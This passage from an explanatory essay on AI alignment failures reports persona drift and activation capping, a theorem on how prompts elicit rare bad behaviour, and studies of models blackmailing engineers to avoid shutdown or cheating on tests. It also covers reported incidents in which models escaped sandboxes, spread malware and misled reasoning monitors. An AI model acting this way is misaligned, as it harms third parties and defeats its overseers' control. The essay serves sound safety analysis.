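The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but it was a poor predictor of how far the model would move from its previous position. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than where the model was before. In one test, Qwen played a broker of inside information and complied with every harmful request. After a run of practical questions, it moved back towards the assistant end of the axis and refused the next harmful request about half the time.

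This may help explain why Luthra's corrections wore off. A correction calls for a sober reply, but its effect fades when the user returns to the delusion. This explanation is harder to reconcile with the finding from real logs that a chatbot's own earlier messages did the most to keep delusional content going. Both could be true if a model returns to its assistant character but still tends to stay consistent with what it has already written.

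Drift made harmful answers more likely but not inevitable. The researchers gave Qwen a role, measured its position on the axis and then asked it a harmful question. The further it was from the assistant end, the more often it complied, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 across the models tested. Models near the assistant end rarely gave harmful answers. The role also mattered, as "demon" produced more harmful answers than "angel" even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

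### Drift and delusional replies

The direct evidence on delusions comes from one staged conversation with Qwen, in which the user became convinced that they were developing a new theory of AI consciousness. Qwen hedged at first, but moved away from its assistant persona as the user pressed it. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen replied that the user was not losing touch with reality, and later called them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

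The researchers replayed the same messages while preventing Qwen from drifting. They call the method activation capping, although it sets a minimum:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the lowest position on the axis that the researchers allow. If $v$ has length 1, $\tau$ is 5 and a reply is at 7, the formula changes nothing. If the reply is at 2, the formula adds 3 in the direction of the assistant, which brings it up to 5. With the cap, Qwen discussed AI consciousness cautiously and stopped encouraging the user's beliefs. In another staged conversation, an uncapped Llama endorsed an isolated user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version identified the user's serious distress.

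The replays are encouraging because they change only the model's activations, and preventing drift improved the replies. This suggests that drift contributes to the bad replies and isn't just a side effect of a disturbing conversation. But a few staged examples are too few to tell how often capping would help, and the user's messages were replayed unchanged, so they couldn't reflect any reaction to the better answers.

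Lu and colleagues tested capping more thoroughly on 1,100 prompts that tell a model to adopt a harmful persona. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, the prompts succeeded at least 65% of the time in every model, so a 60% cut would still leave at least 26% succeeding. The researchers also tried many settings and reported the best, so the effect would probably be slightly smaller on new prompts.

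None of the four capability tests covered fiction or role-play, which a cap seems most likely to impair. A company like Character.AI might therefore not want to use one, but a company with a general-purpose chatbot would risk less. The researchers call use in real products an open problem, and they didn't test any of the leading commercial models.

### A theorem about rare behaviour

Both lines of research suggest that training makes bad characters rare but does not remove them. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, some text can always bring back a behaviour that training has only made rare.

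Their main assumption is that a model's output is a mixture of a bad component and a good one:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

$P(s)$ is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text $s$, $P_-$ is the badly behaved component, $P_+$ is the well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before the conversation starts. Safety training makes $\alpha$ small. Once there is text in the context, the weights change according to Bayes' rule, and the odds in favour of the bad component become

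$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

The second fraction is how much more likely the text is under the bad component than under the good one. In a made-up example, each new sentence in the context is ten times as likely under the bad component as under the good one. The table shows the bad component's weight for a model where it starts at one in a thousand and for a safer model where it starts at one in a million.

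| Sentences in the context | Starting at 1 in 1,000 | Starting at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 9.1% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 50.0% |

Under the theorem, each sentence of a prompt multiplies the odds of the bad component, so the amount of text needed to bring out the behaviour grows only with the logarithm of how rare it is. If each sentence multiplies the odds by ten, a prompt needs only three more sentences to offset training that makes the bad component a thousand times rarer.

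In the full result, Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). They assume that the bad component's average score is at most some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the context. They then prove that there is a text that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, for any positive $\epsilon$, and that its length in sentences is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

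$\beta$ measures how well a single sentence distinguishes the two components. In the invented case, it is the logarithm of 10, about 2.3. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 4.6 sentences for the first model and 7.6 for the second.

The researchers tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model that had been through preference training. They roughly estimated $\alpha$ at between one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion for the behaviours they studied, yet the model's behaviour changed after a few sentences, about as the formula predicted. A protective system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. They also found signs that preference training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish, which would partly cancel the benefit, but they present this only as a conjecture.

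### Objections to the mixture assumption

In theory, any model can be split into two components. Wolf and colleagues justify the split by noting that training text comes from many sources, some of them toxic, and that each source can be a component. This argument suits a model trained only on internet text, but it is weaker after safety training, which changes the whole model and not just the share that each source contributes. The researchers couldn't extract a real bad component from Llama, so they substituted a copy trained to behave badly.

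A more serious problem is the requirement that bad text keep raising the odds of the bad component. Safety training can include conversations in which a user is abusive and the assistant stays calm. An abusive message from a user is then about as likely under the good component as under the bad one, so the second fraction is close to 1 and the odds hardly change however many insults the user sends. Something like this may explain why GPT-5.2's replies to the simulated patient Lee got safer as the evidence of his illness built up.

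A well-behaved assistant would rarely write a bad reply, so a bad reply from the model is strong evidence for the bad component and makes the next bad reply more likely. Good replies have the opposite effect. Wolf and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for conversations, where a user needs more text to change the model's behaviour because the model's own good replies counteract the user's text. This matches the delusion tests, where models that challenged the user early tended to stay firm.

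The theorem also proves only that a harmful context exists. A determined attacker might find one, but a normal user may never produce it. The theorem covers only the model, and a company can also limit the length of conversations, filter the replies or intervene in the activations, as Lu and colleagues did. Wolf and colleagues themselves recommend methods that control the model while it is running.

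The theorem convincingly explains deliberate attacks, but it is less useful for predicting failures in ordinary use, which depend on how often real conversations resemble the dangerous ones. The worrying case is a user who spends months writing mystical fiction with a chatbot, and who can build up a harmful context without meaning to.

### Training on reasons as well as behaviour

If a model falls back on other characters in unfamiliar situations, developers need training that carries over to situations they didn't anticipate. The best evidence that this is possible comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of a different kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic had found that Claude 4 models acting as agents in fictional scenarios sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

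Nearly all of those models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools to act with. Kutasov and colleagues think this training didn't cover the agent scenarios, so the models fell back on what they had learned from the internet about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

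The researchers compared several ways to fix the problem. The table shows how often Sonnet 4 misbehaved after each one, in scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
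| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right behaviour had only a modest effect, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Examples that included good reasons worked far better. One set, in which the AI advised a human facing a dilemma instead of facing one itself, did as well as the best of the others with one twenty-eighth of the text. It also did better on a broader automated assessment of the model's behaviour.

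The quality of the replies seems to have been crucial. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this approach lasted through later reinforcement learning.

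Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from the test, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader training. Judged by the blackmail test alone, the two models would have seemed about equally safe.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working on its own, found training methods that improved other models' scores in all ten categories of alignment failure it worked on, without making the models less capable. This could make repairs much faster, but a better score on the test used to develop a repair is weak evidence that the repair will hold elsewhere.

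Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic researcher was more pessimistic. Jack Lindsey, who also worked on the assistant axis, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov and colleagues found one kind of training that generalized well and several that didn't. They studied agents in ethical dilemmas, where a model can reason its way to the right answer, and don't claim to have solved alignment in general.

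Nobody has yet shown that the method works for hateful, sexual or delusion-reinforcing replies. Delusions would be a good test, because the failures develop slowly and no developer can write an example for every possible belief. A company could train one copy of a model on good replies to deluded users, and another on advice to people worried about a deluded friend. It could then test both on long conversations about beliefs that appeared in neither set. If the second copy did better, that would be a strong reason to teach models why a reply is harmful as well as which replies to avoid.

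## Whether these failures show alignment falling behind capability

Some critics see hateful posts, sexualised pictures and delusional conversations as early signs that developers will lose control of more powerful AI. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers want these outputs gone and try hard to remove them.
2. The outputs persist anyway.
3. Capability keeps growing, and faster than developers' control over it.
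4. So present methods will not control much stronger systems.

The chatbot cases support this argument less well than its proponents suggest, mainly because several companies didn't try very hard to prevent these failures. But there are better reasons to worry about stronger systems, and some of the people most optimistic about alignment accept them.

### Who makes the argument

Scott Alexander made an early version of the argument on his blog Astral Codex Ten in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release. He wrote that OpenAI badly wanted a chatbot that journalists couldn't trick into saying something racist. Some of the smartest people in the world had applied the best techniques they knew, he argued, and the chatbot could still be tricked. He thought more training might keep halving the failures without ever eliminating them.

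Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the argument to delusions in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an August 2025 online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that chatbots were inducing psychosis "even as their developers try hard to get them to stop". They argue that training gives a model only "brittle proxies" for the goals its developers intended, and that the link between its goals and ours will break as capability grows.

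They especially stress that chatbots can explain why it is wrong to encourage a delusion and then do it anyway. The New York Times reported that Allan Brooks escaped a delusion partly by asking a second chatbot, which quickly recognised the first one's claims as baseless. The newspaper's journalists then found that the second chatbot could also encourage delusions.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *LLMs* (2025) that "the makers can't control their own systems" and that the problem "is not getting better". He wrote that capabilities, or at least benchmark scores, were "moving much faster than wisdom and honesty". He draws a different conclusion from Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect successors of today's models to become dangerously powerful. Marcus thinks language models are a "dress rehearsal" for general intelligence, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal"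 for AGI* (2025), and he wants developers to build something more controllable.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the Grok image scandal showed that developers don't fully know how to control their systems, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026) presents Grok's images and antisemitic posts, along with delusional spirals, as one warning about smarter systems.

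*AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo from Yudkowsky and Soares's research institute, MIRI, also cites Grok and delusions but overstates the evidence on both. It links the "MechaHitler" posts to the published instruction about politically incorrect claims, but xAI traced them to different instructions. As evidence of an "outbreak of AI-caused psychosis", it cites 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort reality. That figure is hypothetical, for a very large chatbot, and doesn't count cases of psychosis.

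### Did the companies try?

Meta permitted its chatbots, in writing, to have romantic chats with children. Luka built a payment screen for Replika's sexual pictures, and X left Grok's image editor open for days after the abuse became public. The resulting outputs may be worse than many accidental ones, but they are very weak evidence of whether alignment methods work, because the companies weren't using those methods to prevent them.

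Digital Watch's *Not just bugs* argues that rogue chatbots in general reveal more about human choices than about technical limits. In *No, Grok, No* (July 2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly took Grok's strange outputs as evidence that people were interfering with the chatbot in ways they shouldn't. A company that repeatedly rewrites its chatbot's instructions and barely checks the results will have failures that a more careful company would avoid.

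Differences between companies make this reading more convincing. Claude scored 80 on the Anti-Defamation League's test and Grok scored 21, and the gap between GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 on endorsing delusions was far wider. The companies build their chatbots in broadly similar ways, so gaps this large probably come mostly from differences in priorities and effort. If one company can keep a behaviour rare with present methods, a rival's failure doesn't show that those methods can't control it.

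Delusions are a much better example for the critics, because OpenAI had told its models not to flatter people. Even so, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote only four months after the April 2025 update. They acknowledge that companies had announced little about psychosis specifically, and the efforts they describe were aimed at flattery: a rewritten system prompt, new tests and changes to training. OpenAI released its large update, made with help from clinicians, two months after they wrote. OpenAI also restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers in the month they wrote.

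Yudkowsky himself suggested why a company might not try very hard. He told The New York Times that to a corporation, a person slowly going insane "looks like an additional monthly user" (quoted in Longreads, 2025). OpenAI did try, but it was also protecting a product that people liked, so it's hard to tell how far it was held back by its methods and how far by its reluctance to annoy customers.

### Do the failures persist?

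If "persist" means only that the failure rate is above zero, the claim is true but not very interesting, since medicines and aircraft also fail sometimes. It would be more worrying if failure rates stayed high even when companies made a real effort to lower them.

OpenAI's record on delusions doesn't show alignment falling behind capability. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves quote the company's finding that GPT-5 cut flattering replies from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to produce them, and GPT-5.4 later endorsed delusions about a thirtieth as often as GPT-4o in the replayed conversations. Zeynep Tufekci argued in *‘Garbage in, garbage out’ behind AI’s Nazi meltdown* that developers can only nudge language models with instructions, not control them. She is right about the mechanism, but instructions can still have a large effect. Anthropic's system prompt cut Fable 5.1's failures on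 harmful requests by a factor of eleven.

Later results also count against Marcus's claim that nothing was improving. In June 2025 he wrote that nobody in the industry had "a clue" how to stop models from blackmailing people in tests. By that autumn, Anthropic had almost eliminated blackmail in its own test, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in less familiar situations.

But newer models don't always do better. When OpenAI monitored ordinary use, it found higher rates of hateful and sexual replies from GPT-5.4 than from GPT-5. People have also declared the problem solved too early. The New York Times called 2023 "The Year the Chatbots Were Tamed". Scientific American later described that judgement as premature, in an article whose subheading calls alignment "a buzzword, not a feasible safety goal".

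Yudkowsky and Soares expected companies to reduce AI-induced psychosis, but only through a game of whack-a-mole in which each patch hides one symptom without fixing the cause. This makes their argument hard to refute, which seems to be the complaint behind the title of Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's critique of the pair, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). If fixing a failure can't count against the theory, then the failure is only weak evidence for it.

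Some invented probabilities show why. A reader might start out 50% confident that training leaves a deep flaw in place. She thinks a company would manage to cut a failure by 90% within a year with probability 0.6 if the flaw exists and 0.9 if it doesn't. If the company doesn't manage it, her confidence in the flaw should rise to 80%. If it does, her confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.4$$

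The repair is therefore modest evidence against a deep flaw, even though Yudkowsky and Soares predicted such a repair. They can reasonably reply that 40% is still alarming.

A better test of their theory would use behaviour that no developer had trained against. If patches suppress bad outputs without fixing the cause, a model that has stopped endorsing delusions should still behave as badly as before in unfamiliar situations. The experiments on Claude had mixed results, since broader training generalised much better than narrow training, which generalised poorly.

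### What would it mean for alignment to fall behind?

AI capability is clearly growing. For example, AI has helped to make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But progress on a mathematical proof and the rate of antisemitic replies aren't measured in the same units, so it isn't obvious what it means for capability to outpace alignment.

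One way to compare them is through expected harm:

$$H = N \times p \times c$$

Here $N$ is the number of replies or actions, $p$ is the share that go wrong, $c$ is the average harm per failure and $H$ is the total harm. Alignment improves when $p$ falls, but it keeps up with capability only if $p$ falls fast enough to offset the growth in $N$ and $c$. If failures become ten times rarer while use doubles and each failure does 20 times as much harm, total harm still quadruples.

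*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a Windows on Theory blog post that describes its graphs as intuitions, takes a similar position. It argues that more capable models are also better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. On this view, optimists who point to falling failure rates and pessimists who point to rising danger can both be right.

For most of these outputs, $c$ hasn't grown much. A slur from a 2026 model hurts about as much as one from a 2022 model. Delusions could be an exception if smarter chatbots are more persuasive. Image editing has already been an exception, because better pictures made the abuse more convincing. The harm grows fastest when a model can act by itself, for example by running code or spending money.

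*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares the accuracy and reliability of AI agents on the same tasks and finds that reliability has improved more slowly. Calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness and safety generally improve with model size, but consistency from one run to the next often gets worse. This is the most direct support for the claim that control lags behind capability, though reliability is only part of alignment, since a model can be consistently abusive.

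### Failing at easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between what a model can do and what it does every time. It tested 18 models from several leading companies on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

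The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and with repeated attempts they succeeded at least once in every family. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all the variants.

Compounding errors explain much of that drop. If a model is right with probability $p$ and its mistakes are independent, it gets $n$ answers in a row right with probability $p^n$. At 97%, it gets four in a row right 89% of the time and 16 in a row right 61% of the time.

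Real mistakes cluster, though, so most users of a chatbot might never see a bad reply while a few see dozens. That pattern looks much more like the logs of delusional chats than random errors would.

Commercial motives can't explain the failures on this test, because no company wants its model to miscount mugs and no customer would pay for it. A model can evidently have an ability and use it unreliably without any conflict between its developer's aims and its own. This suggests that chatbots may just be inconsistent when they criticise delusions and then endorse them. Yudkowsky and Soares see the same behaviour as evidence of strange inner drives, but Humanity's First Exam doesn't support that reading.

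The test is weak evidence on whether alignment is falling behind capability, because it measured all the models at about the same time and included no forbidden outputs. The questions also make models look worse than they are. Each family grew from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, and reviewers kept only those where a failure would look absurd. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and they have little to do with a chat about conspiracies. Every question was a single exchange, so the results can't show what happens over months of conversation.

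The comparison between models is, if anything, mildly encouraging. The weakest model could solve nearly every family at least once but solved only 18.6% consistently, compared with 92.4% for the best. Better models seem to close the gap between ability and reliability, even if reliability improves later.

### The case that alignment is solvable

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gives the best-informed case for optimism in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Early in 2025 he was nervous because OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, and most models of the time would blackmail people to avoid being replaced. He feared that more reinforcement learning would make models more deceptive, and wrote an internal memo about this that he says "didn't age well".

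His main evidence comes from automated audits. One AI agent invents a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get the model being tested to misbehave. Another model judges the result. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 was much better aligned than Claude Opus 4 six months earlier. OpenAI's and Google's models had improved too, and GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5.

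Leike's team found and removed training data that made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested. The final model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned. If newer models did well in audits only because they recognised them, reducing that awareness should have made the model look more misaligned. Leike still calls the audits very imperfect, and he is judging his own company's work.

He concludes from this that simple interventions work, since a few new sets of training examples removed most of the blackmail. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, argues that models improve gradually, so developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer's *No,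 alignment isn’t solved* reports both men's views.

The history of chatbots fits this account fairly well. Companies released flawed models, discovered the flaws in public and mostly reduced them. People were harmed along the way, but companies did learn from the failures, and learning this way depends on each failure being small enough to survive.

### One careless developer, or one rare failure

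Good results from careful companies are less reassuring if a single careless one can do enormous damage. A chatbot mainly harms its own users, so overall harm depends on the average quality of the products people use. Grok's image editor, however, harmed people who had never used it. A powerful agent that could attack computer networks would be more like the image editor, so overall harm would depend mostly on the worst developer.

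Consider ten developers in an invented year. Nine each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, and the tenth has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one disaster is

$$1 - 0.999^9 \times 0.9 \approx 10.8\%$$

If the nine careful developers halve their risk, the total falls only to 10.4%. Better alignment research barely helps unless the tenth company uses it. Leike also points out that a model's behaviour can easily be changed for better or worse, and that making an evil version of Claude "would be pretty easy".

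This reply concedes that careful developers can control their models, and attributes the problem to regulation and competition instead. I think that makes it stronger than the original argument. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has written that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try", in a passage that Transformer quotes. If he is right, evidence that companies were negligent shouldn't reassure anyone.

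Even a careful developer's precautions may be inadequate once models act autonomously. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks companies need to make AI "millions of times safer" to match the risks society accepts from nuclear reactors. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the report similarly concludes that safeguards reduce failures but remain insufficient for many high-stakes uses.

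A failure rate that is excellent for a chatbot may be far too high for an agent that can spend money or run code. How bad that is depends on whether something else catches the failures, such as a person who has to approve each payment.

### Models that broke into real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how the disclosure prompted the company to search its own records. Anthropic published a detailed assessment in September, by which time the number of incidents had risen to four.

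All four happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It searched for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, found a disposable email address instead, and used it to upload malicious software to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and one leaked login details that Mythos 5 used to get into a security company's database.

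Mythos 5 wrote throughout the run that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Yet other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown the same computer output without the preceding hours of work. Luthra similarly found that models affirmed delusions in conversation that they criticised in isolation. In both cases, the model's judgement was worse when it was in the middle of a task or a story.

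These incidents strengthen the argument that alignment is falling behind capability. Anthropic clearly didn't want its model to attack strangers, so commercial choice can't explain the attacks as it explains Meta's rules. The company's audits before release also didn't reveal misalignment this severe, which weakens Leike's main evidence. Audits can show steady progress but miss failures in situations they don't cover, and Anthropic had never tested an exercise that had no legitimate solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality.

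These failures don't show that chatbots are getting worse, or that current methods failed with every safeguard in place. Anthropic had told the models to attack a target and had switched off its usual cybersecurity protections. The filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, which is a big improvement but still a terrible rate.

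The incidents also show that a low average failure rate can be misleading. They involved seven runs, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. That is a rate of roughly one in 69 million, far below anything OpenAI's method of forecasting chatbot failures could detect. The rate is low mainly because the dangerous situation was rare, and the failure was common when Anthropic recreated that situation.

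Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, did involve concealment. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that the model created fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and that Anthropic judged its behaviour severely dishonest.

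### From chatbots to stronger systems

Predicting future failures from today's requires a reason to think that present methods will stop working. Yudkowsky and Soares offer their theory of brittle goals. A simpler reason is that people train and test models by judging their outputs, and at some point people will no longer understand those outputs well enough to judge them.

Leike made this argument himself in 2023, when he worked at OpenAI. He and Ilya Sutskever wrote that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence", in a passage that MIRI quotes. He is much more optimistic now, but he still says that researchers are working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand their models' outputs. Greenblatt and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger share the concern. None of them relies on Grok or GPT-4o as evidence, and the problem they describe would remain even if chatbots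 never insulted anyone.

The Mythos 5 incident that Anthropic investigated is a small, early example of the difficulty. The company tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the incident because the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation misled the monitor too. People could still find the mistake by reading the transcript, but they might not be able to if they couldn't follow the system's work.

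Leike proposes building an AI that does alignment research as well as people do, while people can still check its work, and having it solve the harder problem. Windows on Theory doubts that this will be enough. AI can help with the experiments, but companies will meanwhile keep giving models more dangerous work, including the research that makes the next models more capable.
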